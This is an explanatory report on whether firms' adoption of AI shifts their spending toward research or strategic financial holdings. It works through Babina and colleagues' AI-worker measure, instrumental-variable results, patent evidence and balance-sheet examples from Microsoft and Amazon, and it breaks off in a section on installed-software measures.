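# AI adoption and company investment in innovation and financial assets: the evidence

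## The question and the terms it uses

Companies divide their money among research, equipment, cash and the shares or bonds of other organisations. Since about 2012, many companies, including some well outside the technology industry, have adopted artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in the form of machine learning. Machine learning software finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to predict or classify. Economists have begun to ask whether companies use their money differently after adopting AI. In this report, "AI adoption" means a firm's use of AI or machine learning in its own work or products, however a given study measures it.

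The question has two parts. The first is whether AI adoption shifts company money toward innovation investment, meaning spending intended to produce new products or methods, mainly research and development. The second is whether it shifts money toward strategic financial holdings, meaning financial assets that a firm keeps for a business purpose beyond their return, mostly equity stakes in other firms. A company can increase one without the other, so the two parts need separate answers.

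The research is also split between innovation and financial assets. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) is a central study on innovation and follows listed US companies from 2010 to 2018. Much of the work on financial assets concerns China and often covers digital technology in general, including AI. *Digital Transformation and Corporate Financial Asset Allocation* (Guo, Liang and Shen, 2025) takes this broader approach with Chinese listed firms from 2010 to 2022. Guo, Liang and Shen also credit Babina and colleagues with finding a 2.4% rise in strategic financial holdings, a figure that needs to be traced to its source before anyone relies on it.

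### Where the money appears in company accounts

A firm records most research spending, such as researchers' pay, as an expense and subtracts it from that year's profit. This spending creates no asset on the balance sheet, the statement of what the firm owns and owes, though international accounting rules make an exception for some late-stage development costs. Spending on buildings, machines and servers is capital expenditure, so the firm records an asset and spreads its cost over the years of use. Financial assets also appear on the balance sheet, in several places. Short-term financial assets are cash and securities held for trading. Long-term ones are equity stakes, bonds that the firm means to hold to maturity, and similar holdings that it keeps for years.

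The annual report of Microsoft (2026) gives a real case, in billions of dollars:

| Balance-sheet line | Main contents | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | Bank balances and debt very close to maturity | 30.2 | 20.9 |
| Short-term investments | Mostly US government securities and corporate bonds | 64.3 | 55.9 |
| Equity and other investments | Stakes in other companies, and some bonds | 15.4 | 36.3 |
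| Property and equipment, net | Land, buildings, servers | 205.0 | 313.1 |

"Equity and other investments" comes closest to strategic financial holdings, and it is still a mixture. Of the $36.3 billion in June 2026, $9.1 billion was debt, most of it US government securities. The same line holds Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which Microsoft records by the equity method. Under this method, as the IASB's *IAS 28 Investments in Associates and Joint Ventures* defines it, the investor first enters the stake at cost and then adjusts it for its share of later changes in the other firm's net assets. (The IASB is the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules that many countries outside the United States use.)

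Amazon's stake in Anthropic, another AI developer, took a different form. Amazon held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and some of these became nonvoting preferred stock in early 2026. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) found the details in a footnote under "Non-Marketable Securities". A researcher who collected only equity-method stakes would have missed Amazon's investment.

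Company accounts have no line called "strategic". The IASB staff paper *Equity instruments and other comprehensive income* (2022) reports that the board considered a separate treatment for "strategic investments" but concluded that a clear principle for identifying them would be "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to develop. Companies and others who commented on the rules used the term in different senses, and some just meant long-term investments. The rules do distinguish whether a firm holds an equity stake for trading and whether it has significant influence over the other company, but neither test establishes why the firm bought the stake.

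Guo and colleagues label all long-term holdings "strategic" because they take such holdings to reflect strategic positioning. Their long-term measure is the sum of long-term equity investments, bonds, investment property, and interest and dividends that the firm has yet to receive, divided by total assets. An office block that a manufacturer lets to tenants therefore counts in the same way as a stake in a key supplier.

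### Growth and shift

A hypothetical firm spends 20 on research and 60 on equipment and puts 20 into financial assets, for a total of 100. After adopting AI, it does well and raises all three amounts by a fifth, to 24, 72 and 24. Its research spending has grown by 20%, but research still gets 20% of the total, and the shares going to equipment and financial assets have not changed either.

Suppose instead that only research rises, from 20 to 24. The total is then 104, and the share of research goes from 20% to about 23%. This is a shift, meaning a change in the shares of a firm's money that go to different uses. Research spending rises by 20% in both cases, so a study that looks only at research spending could not tell them apart. The share of research can also rise when the firm spends no more on it. If the firm leaves research at 20 and cuts equipment from 60 to 40, the share of research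 rises to 25%. Showing a shift toward innovation therefore requires both the amount and the share.

Most studies of AI and innovation measure increases in levels, such as sales, research spending or patent counts. Patents and trademarks are outputs of innovation, not spending. Babina and colleagues mainly study outcomes of this kind, and find that firms that invest more in AI also sell more and employ more people. A firm that is growing in every area would probably spend more on research even if its managers never changed their priorities.

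The Chinese work on financial assets usually measures them as a share of total assets. This is a better start, but it covers only one side of the example above. The ratio describes what a firm owns at the end of the year, whereas research is money spent during the year, so the two do not add up to a common total. Research spending can even distort the ratio. Suppose a firm has assets of 100, including 5 in long-term stakes, and pays 10 in cash for research. Its assets fall to 90, and the long-term share rises from 5% to 5.6%, though the firm has bought no stake. If it had spent the 10 on machines, total assets would have stayed at 100 and the share at 5%.

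Price changes can do the same on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* reported that about $16.8 billion of Amazon's pre-tax income in one quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its investment in Anthropic. Microsoft had net gains of $6.5 billion on OpenAI in its 2026 financial year, mainly an accounting gain from OpenAI's recapitalisation. Such gains raise the recorded value of a holding even if the company put no new money into it that year.

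### Why AI adoption might move money

AI could increase innovation by making experiments less costly. Developing a product takes many lengthy trials, most of which fail. Babina and colleagues describe AI as a prediction technology that uses large datasets to identify which projects look promising, so a firm wastes fewer trials and learns more from each. Their example is the drug company Moderna, where AI algorithms contributed to the development and production of a first vaccine dose in 65 days. AI can also become part of the product, as in Caterpillar's "smart" machinery, or help a firm find out what its customers want.

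Cheaper experiments mean more innovation, but not necessarily more spending on it. If AI halves the cost of a trial, research spending rises only when the firm runs more than twice as many trials. The argument therefore supports a firmer prediction about new products than about research budgets. Babina and colleagues also raise the rival possibility that firms use AI mainly to make their existing products at lower cost, in which case there would be little reason to expect many new ones.

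Theories make opposite predictions about how AI affects a firm's investment in financial assets. One holds that firms have limited resources and put them where the return is highest. *Motivations and Economic Consequences of Corporate Financialization* (Zhou, 2025), a dissertation on 2,154 Chinese listed firms, traces this idea to the economist James Tobin and to later work by Özgür Orhangazi and Firat Demir. When factories earn less than securities or property, firms buy securities and property. Economists call this financialisation, the movement of a non-financial firm's money or profits from its own operations to financial assets. By the same reasoning, if AI raises the return on a firm's own operations, the firm should move money out of financial assets and back into the business.

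Zhou's own estimates point weakly in that direction. When return on assets was one percentage point higher, the financial share was about 0.03 percentage points lower, compared with an average share of 6.8%. Zhou also discusses an older motive, precautionary saving, in which a firm holds assets it can sell quickly in a bad year. AI might reduce the need for this reserve if it improves forecasts, though risky research projects might increase it.

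Guo and colleagues expect the opposite of what the argument from returns implies. They argue that digital technology lowers the cost of finding and judging investments. A firm with better data can spot underpriced assets, track their risks as they change, and reach new markets, so financial investment becomes more attractive. This is plausible, but several of their supporting cases come from financial firms (J.P. Morgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs) and are weak evidence about how a manufacturer will invest.

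A further reason, which applies only to cash, is that intangible assets (knowledge, software, skills) are hard to borrow against. A lender will accept a building as security for a loan but is unlikely to accept a team of engineers or an algorithm. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and colleagues (2022), in *Rising Intangible Capital, Shrinking Debt Capacity, and the U.S. Corporate Savings Glut*, built a model in which only physical capital can serve as collateral, so firms that come to depend on intangible assets can borrow less and hold more cash. In the model, this effect accounts for three-quarters of the upward trend in the average cash ratios of US companies. In *Fragile New Economy* (Li 2025), firms likewise hoard liquidity to pay for intangibles that they cannot easily pledge as collateral. AI is largely an intangible asset because it depends so heavily on skilled people, so AI adopters should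 hold more cash.

Babina and colleagues found that US firms with more cash relative to their assets in 2010 later increased their AI worker share, the percentage of employees whose jobs directly involve AI, by more than other firms did. This makes the prediction harder to test. If a study finds that AI adopters hold more cash, the reason may be only that firms with more cash can afford AI.

None of these arguments is specific to strategic financial holdings. The argument from returns applies equally to all financial assets, the argument from collateral concerns cash, and the argument from better information applies to government bonds as well as to stakes in suppliers. A theory of why AI adoption would lead a firm to buy lasting stakes in other companies would have to start from the business purpose of those stakes, such as access to a technology that the firm cannot build itself.

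### The basic statistical tools

The usual starting point is a regression of this form, which Guo and colleagues use with a digital-technology score in the place of AI:

$$Y_{it} = \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for firm $i$ in year $t$, such as long-term financial assets as a share of total assets. $AI_{it}$ is the firm's AI adoption, $X_{it}$ stands for controls such as size, debt and profitability, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained part of the outcome. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, is the difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of AI adoption, holding the other terms fixed. The regression tests for growth when $Y_{it}$ is the logarithm of research spending, but testing for a shift requires $Y_{it}$ to be a share.

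The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ are fixed effects. The firm effect $\alpha_i$ removes every lasting difference between firms, so the regression compares a firm with itself in other years. The year effect $\delta_t$ removes shocks that hit all firms in the same year, such as a recession. Neither removes the effect of a change within one firm, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who buys AI and doubles the research budget in the same year.

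Zhou's dissertation mishandles year effects in one regression, which includes the average profit margin of the real estate industry to test whether high property profits draw firms into financial assets. That margin is apparently one number per year, the same for all firms, so the year effects already absorb it. The coefficients on the control variables are identical to the last printed digit with or without the margin. Zhou reports a positive and significant effect of the margin, but the regression cannot separate that effect from anything else that happened in those years.

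A long-difference regression uses a firm's change over many years instead of its year-to-year movements. Babina and colleagues relate the change in each outcome between 2010 and 2018 to the change in AI worker share over the same period. This suits a technology that firms adopt slowly and that takes time to affect their results. About 70% of the adopting firms in their data brought in AI workers over several years, and sales rose only two or three years afterwards. The method leaves out companies that failed or were bought during the period, because a firm must exist at both ends.

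Difference-in-differences compares the change in firms that received a treatment with the change in firms that did not. If the financial share rises from 5% to 8% among treated firms and from 5% to 6% among the others, the estimate is two percentage points. The method assumes that without the treatment both groups would have moved in parallel. In the staggered version, firms enter treatment in different years. Guo and colleagues count a firm with medium or high digital intensity as treated from the year its digital transformation begins. The firm chooses that year, and may choose one in which its finances were about to change anyway.

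An instrumental variable is a way around such choices. The researcher looks for a factor that affects AI adoption but should not affect the outcome in any other way, and then uses only the part of adoption that this factor predicts. Babina and colleagues use firms' long-standing hiring ties to universities with strong AI research. Firms with these ties had recruited from those universities since before companies had much commercial interest in AI, so they could hire AI graduates more easily when demand took off. The ties could still affect the outcome in other ways, because a firm that recruits from leading universities may do well for many reasons. Babina and colleagues therefore also control for a firm's ties to universities strong in computer science generally and to the ten highest-ranked universities.

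## US firms measured by the AI workers they employ

Company accounts don't report AI investment separately, so Babina and colleagues estimate it from the number of AI workers a firm employs. They reason that AI depends on expertise more than most technologies do. A factory can run an industrial robot with much the same staff, but a firm that wants to use machine learning needs people who can build models and fit them to its data. AI also requires data and computing power, but firms that invest heavily in these tend to hire such people as well, so the number of AI workers can serve as a proxy for the firm's total investment in AI.

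Babina and colleagues use two commercial datasets to count AI workers at US firms. Burning Glass Technologies collected about 180 million US job postings from 2007 and from 2010 to 2018, and tagged each with the skills it required. Cognism collected about 535 million résumés and online profiles worldwide, which cover roughly 64% of the US workforce in 2018. The researchers use the job postings to learn which skills signal AI work, and the résumés to count the people who do it.

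### From skills to a share of workers

Earlier researchers usually wrote a list of AI terms and searched for them. A list of this kind goes out of date quickly, and it reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. Babina and colleagues start from only four core skills (artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision) and let the postings decide the rest. Each of about 15,000 skills receives a score:

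$$w_s = \frac{\text{number of postings that require skill } s \text{ and mention a core AI skill}}{\text{number of postings that require skill } s}$$

A posting mentions a core skill if one appears in its requirements or job title. TensorFlow, a software library for building machine learning models, scores 0.9, because 90% of the postings that ask for it also mention a core AI skill. Microsoft Office scores 0.003. Many skills score between these two. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021) give 0.26 for logistic regression, an old statistical technique that AI specialists also use, and 0.12 for the programming language Python in their slides on the method, *Measuring Firms’ Technology Use with Employees’ Job Data*.

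A posting's score is the average score of its required skills, and a posting counts as an AI job if that average is above 0.1. One example in the slides asks for eight skills. Machine learning scores 1, text mining scores 0.63, three skills in handling large datasets score between 0.16 and 0.29, and three more general skills score 0.04 or less. The average is 0.29, so the posting counts as an AI job. A posting for a "Developer Programs Engineer" scores 0.15 because it asks for TensorFlow, although its title doesn't mention AI. A posting for a parking attendant scores 0.

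Résumés have no standard list of skills, so Babina and colleagues use a cruder method, searching each job that a person has held for the 67 terms with the highest scores. Someone counts as an AI worker in a given year if their job title or description contains one of the terms. They also count if one of the terms appears in a patent of theirs from that year or the two after it, or in a publication or award from that year or the next. The AI worker share is the number of these people divided by all the firm's US employees in the data. Staff who joined through a takeover count as employees of the buyer, so the share includes AI workers gained by acquiring a start-up.

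AI workers made up only 0.04% of employees at US public companies in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. Growth varied widely between firms. Between 2010 and 2018, the median firm did not raise its share, while the firm at the 90th percentile raised it by 0.35 percentage points and the firm at the 99th by 2.22 points. At a company with 10,000 US employees, those increases would mean 35 and 222 more AI workers.

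Babina and colleagues state all their results per standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values spread around their average. Because half the firms are at zero and a few are far above the rest, a firm one standard deviation above the average is more unusual here than in most datasets. Such a firm adopted AI seriously, and the estimates mostly compare firms like it with those that did little or nothing.

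Firms can also use AI that they buy from other companies. To check whether this affected their results, Babina and colleagues searched the résumés for about a hundred such products, including IBM Watson and Salesforce Einstein, and added the people who mentioned them to the count of AI workers. The growth results stayed much the same.

### Growth in sales, jobs and market value

The main analysis leaves out the technology sector (information companies and professional, scientific and technical services), because its subject is firms that use AI and not firms that invent it. In 2010 there were 3,735 other listed US companies with usable accounts. Matching them to the résumés left 2,668, and requiring at least 20 US jobs in the data in both 2010 and 2018 left 1,993. Of these, 1,472 still reported sales and employees in 2018, and 1,052 had complete data on every control variable. These 1,052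 firms make up the main regression:

$$\Delta Y_i = \beta\,\Delta ShareAI_i + \gamma X_{i,2010} + \lambda_{s} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta Y_i$ is the change in the logarithm of sales (or another outcome) at firm $i$ from 2010 to 2018, and $\Delta ShareAI_i$ is the change in its AI worker share over the same years, in standard deviations. The controls $X_{i,2010}$ cover the firm's sales, cash, age and workforce in 2010, along with the average wage in its industry and the labour market where it operates. The sector term $\lambda_s$ limits the comparison to firms in the same broad industry. The regression gives more weight to firms with more résumés in 2010, so large employers influence the estimates most.

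A firm whose AI worker share rose by one standard deviation more than another's also had 19.5% more growth in sales over the eight years, 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value (counting debts as well as shares). Babina and colleagues read these percentages directly from the log coefficients, which understates them a little. The sales coefficient of 0.195 converts exactly to 21.5%. The statistical uncertainty is much larger than this difference, since the standard error of 0.069 gives a 95% confidence interval for sales of about 6% to 33%.

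The controls hardly change the sales estimate, which is 0.202 without them. Grouping firms by the size of their AI investments, which does not depend on standard deviations, gives a similar result. The quarter of firms with the largest AI investments increased their sales by 31% more than the others did, and the top tenth by 54% more.

To explain how a few dozen specialists could add a fifth to the sales of a company of 10,000, Babina and colleagues point out that inventors with patents are a similarly small part of the US workforce (0.13% to 0.24%) and that small groups of this kind can have a disproportionate effect on a firm. They also warn that their estimate does not mean a firm could hire AI workers, change nothing else and expect about 2% more sales growth a year. Because new products also need other inputs, such as equipment and ordinary staff, Babina and colleagues decline to treat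 the figures as the return on an investment in AI. The AI worker share is best understood as a marker for a set of changes that the firm made at about the same time.

Some of those changes might have nothing to do with AI. A firm that modernises may hire database specialists, install robots and recruit machine learning engineers in the same few years. Babina and colleagues measure these other kinds of hiring from job postings and add them to the regression, and the AI estimate barely changes. Other information technology matters too. In the 2021 slides, which use slightly different estimates from an earlier draft, one standard deviation more growth in ordinary IT workers went with about 14% more sales, compared with about 21% for AI workers.

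The growth came late. To trace its timing, Babina and colleagues use yearly data and a regression that includes AI hiring from several different years at once:

$$Y_{it} = \sum_{k=-2}^{5} \delta_k\,\Delta ShareAI_{i,t-k} + \alpha_i + \lambda_{nt} + \theta_{st} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The coefficient $\delta_3$, for example, measures the difference in this year's sales associated with AI hiring three years ago. The regression includes fixed effects for each firm, and for each year within each industry and state. Sales barely moved at first. After two to three years they were 1.5% to 2% higher for each standard deviation of one year's AI hiring, and they stayed at about that level up to the fifth year. One would expect a delay of this length if a firm has to recruit people, organise its data and develop a product before it has anything new to sell.

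The coefficients with negative $k$ test whether growth came before AI investment. They relate this year's sales to AI hiring one and two years later, and they are close to zero, so firms that were about to invest in AI were not already growing faster than others. This test covers only the two years before the hiring, but a second check also suggests that growth did not come first. AI hiring from 2010 to 2015 predicted sales growth from 2015 to 2020, with somewhat smaller estimates over the shorter period.

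### The university instrument

A firm might still hire AI workers because it expects demand for its products to rise, and that demand would explain both the hiring and the sales. The instrument, a firm's earlier recruitment from universities strong in AI research, is meant to address this problem. It relies on the scarcity of AI specialists in the 2010s.

To identify the universities, Babina and colleagues assembled a list of 355 journals and conference series devoted to AI and classified researchers by where they published. A university counts as strong in AI if the number of its AI researchers was in the top 5% in at least one year from 2005 to 2009, with a second route for smaller technical institutions where AI researchers were an unusually large share of the faculty. The list includes Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the University of Maryland. It is not simply a list of prestigious universities,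 since only half of the top 20 in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking are on it. The instrument for firm $i$ is then

$$IV_i = \sum_u s_{iu}^{2010}\, AIstrong_u$$

where $s_{iu}^{2010}$ is the share of the firm's science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from university $u$, and $AIstrong_u$ is 1 for a university on the list and 0 for any other. If 30% of a firm's engineers and scientists came from listed universities, its score is 0.3.

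The argument depends on the supply of graduates diverging between universities strong in AI and the rest, and it did. In 2012, fewer than 0.5% of new graduates from either group went into AI jobs. By 2018 the figure was about 1.5% at the universities strong in AI and still below 0.5% elsewhere. Firms also tend to return to the same universities. On average, a firm recruited 18% of its new graduates from a single university and 44% from five.

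An instrument is useful only if it predicts adoption well. Economists judge this with an F-statistic, which by convention should be at least 10. For the growth results it was between 12.7 and 19.5, depending on the controls, which is adequate but not by a wide margin. With all controls included, one standard deviation more exposure to these universities predicted 0.46 standard deviations more growth in the share of AI workers.

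| Growth from 2010 to 2018 per standard deviation of AI investment | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with the instrument and all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5% | 32% |
| Employment | 18.1% | 33% |
| Market value | 22.3% | 36% |

The instrumented estimates are larger, but this is weak evidence that the true effect is larger. The standard error for sales more than doubles, to 0.152, and the confidence interval runs from about 2% to 61%, which easily includes the ordinary estimate of 19.5%. Babina and colleagues say that the two sets of estimates do not differ statistically and accept that the gap may be chance. They also suggest two possible reasons for a real gap. Errors in counting AI workers would push the ordinary estimate toward zero, and firms with poor prospects may have turned to AI because they had less to lose by experimenting. The instrument therefore supports the direction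 of the result but provides very little information about its size.

The estimates also depend on the controls. Without the state fixed effects and the controls for earlier growth, the instrumented estimates are 0.510 for sales and 0.712 for employment. The market value estimate in the table is significant only at the 10% level.

Babina and colleagues ran several checks on the instrument. Firms with close ties to the listed universities had not grown faster than others from 2000 to 2008, before AI could have helped them. These firms also had not raised the share of graduates they hired from those universities between 2005 and 2010, as they might have done if they had foreseen the AI boom. The results also held when the researchers excluded, one at a time, the three universities with the most AI faculty (Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign).

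### Patents, trademarks and productivity

A firm can grow by introducing new products or by making the same goods more cheaply, so growth alone is not evidence of innovation. Babina and colleagues therefore look separately for new products and for lower costs or higher productivity. They classify a patent as a product patent if more than half of its claims concern a product, and as a process patent if more than half concern a method. They also use trademarks as a sign of new products, because companies register them when a product or service is ready for sale. All estimates below include controls and are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of the AI worker share.

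| Change from 2010 to 2018 | Estimate | Standard error | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product patents (log) | 0.239 | 0.031 | 619 |
| Trademarks (log) | 0.134 | 0.078 | 550 |
| Product mix | 0.059 | 0.038 | 958 |
| Process patents (log) | 0.014 | 0.054 | 619 |
| Sales per worker (log) | 0.013 | 0.022 | 1,052 |
| Total factor productivity (log) | −0.003 | 0.037 | 977 |
| Operating expenses (log) | 0.191 | 0.065 | 1,052 |

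The clearest finding is an increase of about 23% in product patents. Trademarks rose by about 13%, but the 95% confidence interval for this estimate just includes zero.

The product mix variable measures how much a firm's description of its products changes from one annual report to the next. These descriptions changed more at firms that invested in AI, but the result is not significant once the regression includes the controls. The 2021 slides, which used somewhat different controls, reported an estimate of 0.114 for the same outcome, significant at the 1% level. Because the estimate halves when the controls change, it is weak evidence of a link between AI investment and product mix.

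The results are less clear when the instrument is used. The estimates for product patents and trademarks are positive in all four versions of the regression, but each is significant in only two, and the estimate for product mix is never significant.

The patent result may also be flawed, because an employee who obtains a patent containing an AI term counts as an AI worker for that reason alone. A firm that patents more AI inventions will therefore show both more AI workers and more patents, even if nothing else has changed. The problem is limited, because process patents should show a similar effect but did not rise, and because the measure based on job postings, which doesn't use patents, gives similar results for product innovation.

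The data show almost no sign of lower costs or higher productivity. Operating expenses grew about as fast as sales. Sales per worker and total factor productivity (the part of revenue not explained by a firm's capital and number of employees) did not change. Process patents also stayed flat, and the data are precise enough to suggest that any increase was smaller than the increase in product patents. The confidence interval for process patents ends at about 12%, while the interval for product patents begins at 18%.

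Babina and colleagues consider two reasons they could have missed a gain in productivity. First, both of their productivity measures use revenue, so the gain would not appear if AI let a firm produce more and the firm then cut its prices. The researchers looked for a change in markups and found none. Second, the gain might take longer to arrive, because firms first spend years building up knowledge that doesn't appear in their accounts. The researchers still found no significant increase when they related AI hiring in 2010–2014 to productivity growth up to 2018.

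Morse and Nain, who study what they call AI-absorbing innovation, also find that it raises employment and that automation is not the main reason for its effects. But they attribute the growth in output to new processes as well as new products. Babina and colleagues may have found no increase in process patents because of how they measure AI, or because companies keep many improvements in their methods secret instead of patenting them.

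### Research spending and the question of a shift

None of these outcomes measures spending on innovation. The article reports changes in research spending only to show that the AI worker share is a meaningful measure. Across firms, the change in the share from 2010 to 2018 has a correlation of 0.27 with the change in log research and development spending, after adjusting for industry. Babina and colleagues take this as a sign that adopting AI involves a lot of experimentation.

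A correlation of 0.27 is modest. It means that differences in AI hiring are associated with about 7% of the variation in how research budgets changed. The correlation is calculated without the controls used in the growth regressions, and without the instrument. Some of it may also come from accounting, because a company that hires machine learning engineers to develop a product normally records their pay as research spending, so the same hires raise both numbers.

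The correlation also does not show whether research grew faster than the rest of the firm, which a shift requires. One standard deviation more AI investment went with 0.27 standard deviations more growth in research spending and, in the version without controls, 0.202 more growth in the logarithm of sales. By a rough calculation, research grew faster than sales only if the standard deviation of research growth was larger than about 0.75 (0.202 divided by 0.27). At that value, a firm one standard deviation above the average would have ended up with slightly more than twice the research budget of an average firm. That is possible over eight years, but the correlation does not show whether it happened. If the standard deviation was smaller, research would have fallen as a share of sales at the firms that adopted AI, while still growing in dollars.

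The other results look more like growth. Operating expenses, which include most research spending, rose by 19.1% and sales by 19.5%. Costs therefore kept pace with revenue, and there is no sign of a general rise in spending on future products. Product patents, the strongest innovation result, rose only slightly more than sales. The two regressions use different samples of firms, and patents need not rise in proportion to a firm's size, but a firm that is a fifth larger and has about a fifth more product patents has not obviously become more innovative for its size.

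Product patents rose at the adopting firms and process patents did not, so the firms' patents shifted toward new products. This is a change in the direction of their innovation, and it doesn't measure how much of their money they spent on innovation.

Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020) measure AI adoption by the demand for AI skills in online job postings in *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*, a preliminary draft. They find that adoption is associated with higher capital expenditure, research spending and total investment, but they find no robust link with productivity. If equipment and research both rise with the size of the firm, the simplest explanation is that adopters are expanding in all areas. The link with research and capital spending comes from AI skills among managers, while AI skills among IT specialists show no robust link with any of the firm's results. Managers decide budgets,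 so this may mean that AI changes spending only when managers understand it. It may equally mean that ambitious managers both seek out AI skills and spend more.

Workforce data offer better evidence of a change in proportions. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) find that firms investing in AI come to employ a larger share of people with university degrees, and more specialists in science, engineering and IT. The share of junior staff rises, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fall. Growth alone cannot raise a group's share of the workforce, so these changes suggest that adopters shift at least their payroll toward people who could develop new products, although a scientist or programmer may just as well maintain existing systems.

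### Cash came before AI

The article by Babina and colleagues contains one result on financial assets. To find out what kind of firm went on to invest in AI, they used nine characteristics of 1,731 firms in 2010, including sales, age, debt and profitability, to predict the change in the AI worker share over the next eight years. Cash as a proportion of total assets was one of the strongest predictors.

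With all nine characteristics in the regression, its coefficient is 3.233. The cash ratio is a fraction, so ten percentage points are 0.10, and

$$3.233 \times 0.10 \approx 0.32.$$

A firm that held 25% of its assets in cash in 2010 would be expected to raise its AI worker share by about a third of a standard deviation more than an otherwise similar firm that held 15%. The uncertainty range is about 0.16 to 0.49 standard deviations. The estimate rises to 0.40 if the regression includes only cash and industry. Larger firms also invested more in AI. Research spending relative to sales had no robust effect, and neither did profitability once the regression included the other characteristics.

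The cash figures are from 2010, before the AI hiring, so the result links earlier cash to later hiring and doesn't show how AI adoption affected a firm's cash. The firms probably hadn't saved up for AI in particular, since commercial interest in it became widespread only around 2012. A more natural explanation is that intangible assets are hard to borrow against, so a company that wants to hire machine learning engineers needs its own money, and those that already had plenty could move first.

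Cash is also the opposite of a strategic holding, because firms keep it to spend at short notice. The article has no estimate of how AI adoption affects equity stakes or other long-term financial assets, so the 2.4% rise that Guo, Liang and Shen attribute to the article needs another explanation.

The follow-up paper *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence on cash holdings. It finds that sales, earnings and cash flows fluctuate less at firms that invest more in AI than at other firms. Firms with steadier cash flows need less precautionary saving, so AI adoption should eventually reduce the cash they want to hold. Steadier income would also make it easier to commit money to either long-term research or a stake that cannot be sold quickly.

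### After 2018

All the main estimates describe an early form of AI. The résumé data stop in 2018, partly because people are slow to update their profiles. At that time, firms were using machine learning mainly to predict, classify and detect. For example, Caterpillar used it to manage inventory and JPMorgan used it to model loan defaults. Generative models, which produce text, images and computer code, reached most companies only after ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. AI workers were a good marker of adoption in the 2010s, when they were scarce and firms could do little AI work without them. They are probably a less complete marker today, because a firm can subscribe to a generative model and use it with few specialists of its own.

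In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) use a new measure of AI investment based on AI-skilled employment, which covers technologies from machine learning to generative models and AI agents. They find that AI investment has been associated with higher productivity growth in recent years, though not over the previous decade. Long (2026) reports the size of the gain in *Fact of the Week*, a series by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity. This is roughly one point a year. Babina adds in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gain builds up gradually over several years.

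Babina, He and Jiang trace the gain to organisation capital, which is lasting knowledge that belongs to the firm and is built into its systems and ways of working. An example would be an AI system that records how experienced staff solve a problem so that others can do the same. The researchers use job descriptions to judge which jobs create such knowledge. Long reports that 58% of AI jobs do, compared with 31% of other jobs. The productivity gains come from those AI jobs and are largest at firms that started with little organisation capital.

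The argument from returns is that firms will move money out of financial assets and into their own business if AI makes that business more productive. There was little evidence of such a productivity gain from 2010 to 2018, when firms that adopted AI grew larger but not more productive. There has been more evidence since 2018, so a study of how firms divide their money in these later years would be a fairer test of the argument.

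It would also face a new measurement problem. Spending on organisation capital is an investment, since the firm pays now for benefits that last for years, but much of it goes to salaries, which firms record as running costs. A company could move a good deal of money toward AI-based systems of this kind without any change in its reported research spending or its financial assets.

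## US firms measured by installed AI software and by annual-report text

The AI worker share rises gradually, so it doesn't show clearly when a firm adopted AI. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu date adoption using the SWZD Historical Company Intelligence Database, a commercial database that lists the IT products installed at each of a company's sites and when the company installed them. SWZD interviews senior IT executives and adds information from websites, job postings, documents and vendors' customer lists. It says it captures about 90% of the world's IT purchases.

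Acharya and colleagues date a firm's adoption of AI to the year an AI product first appears at any of its sites. The products include free software libraries such as TensorFlow and scikit-learn, cloud machine learning services from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, and tools for labelling data. The data end in 2021, so they don't cover ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

This method finds firms that use AI without advertising AI jobs, but it records only whether a firm has installed AI software. A manufacturer that installs scikit-learn in one laboratory counts the same as a retailer that runs its whole supply chain on machine learning.

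The sample consists of 2,600 listed US companies outside finance that each filed at least one successful patent application between 2011 and 2021, and 791,040 in total. Of these firms, 518 adopted AI during the period, the earliest in 2016. Adopters were much larger and filed about 66 patents a year on average, compared with 9 for the other firms. Adoption was most common in transportation (45% of firms) and rare among drug companies (5%).

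### The stacked comparison

Firms adopted AI in different years, which causes trouble for an ordinary difference-in-differences regression. A firm that adopted in 2016 can end up in the comparison group for one that adopted in 2019. If AI is still raising the first firm's patent count, the second firm's gain looks too small. Acharya and colleagues avoid this with a "stacked" design:

1. They group the adopters by year of adoption.
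2. For each group, they take the years from five before adoption to five after it, as far as the data reach.
3. They add comparison firms for the same calendar years. These are firms that never adopted, and later adopters in the years before they adopted.
4. They put the separate datasets on top of one another and estimate a single regression.

For patents the regression is

$$E[Y_{i,c,t+h}] = \exp(\beta_h\,AI_{i,c,t} + \alpha_{i,c} + \psi_{t+h,c})$$

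Here $Y$ is the number of patents that firm $i$ files $h$ years after year $t$, with $h$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. $AI$ is 1 once the firm has adopted and 0 before. The fixed effects $\alpha$ and $\psi$ are separate for each group $c$, so the regression compares adopters only with firms in the same group. The exponential form suits counts with many zeros, and under it a coefficient of 0.175 is an increase of $e^{0.175} - 1$, or 19.1%.

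The data end in 2021, so the estimated effect three years after adoption comes only from firms that had adopted by 2018. The later estimates therefore describe early adopters.

### More patents, of several kinds

Relative to their earlier levels, adopters filed 14% more patents than the comparison firms one year after adoption and 19% more after three years. Acharya and colleagues also measure the patents' characteristics. The table gives the estimates after three years. The last column comes from a check in which they reweight the comparison firms to resemble the adopters in size, cash and market value relative to book value.

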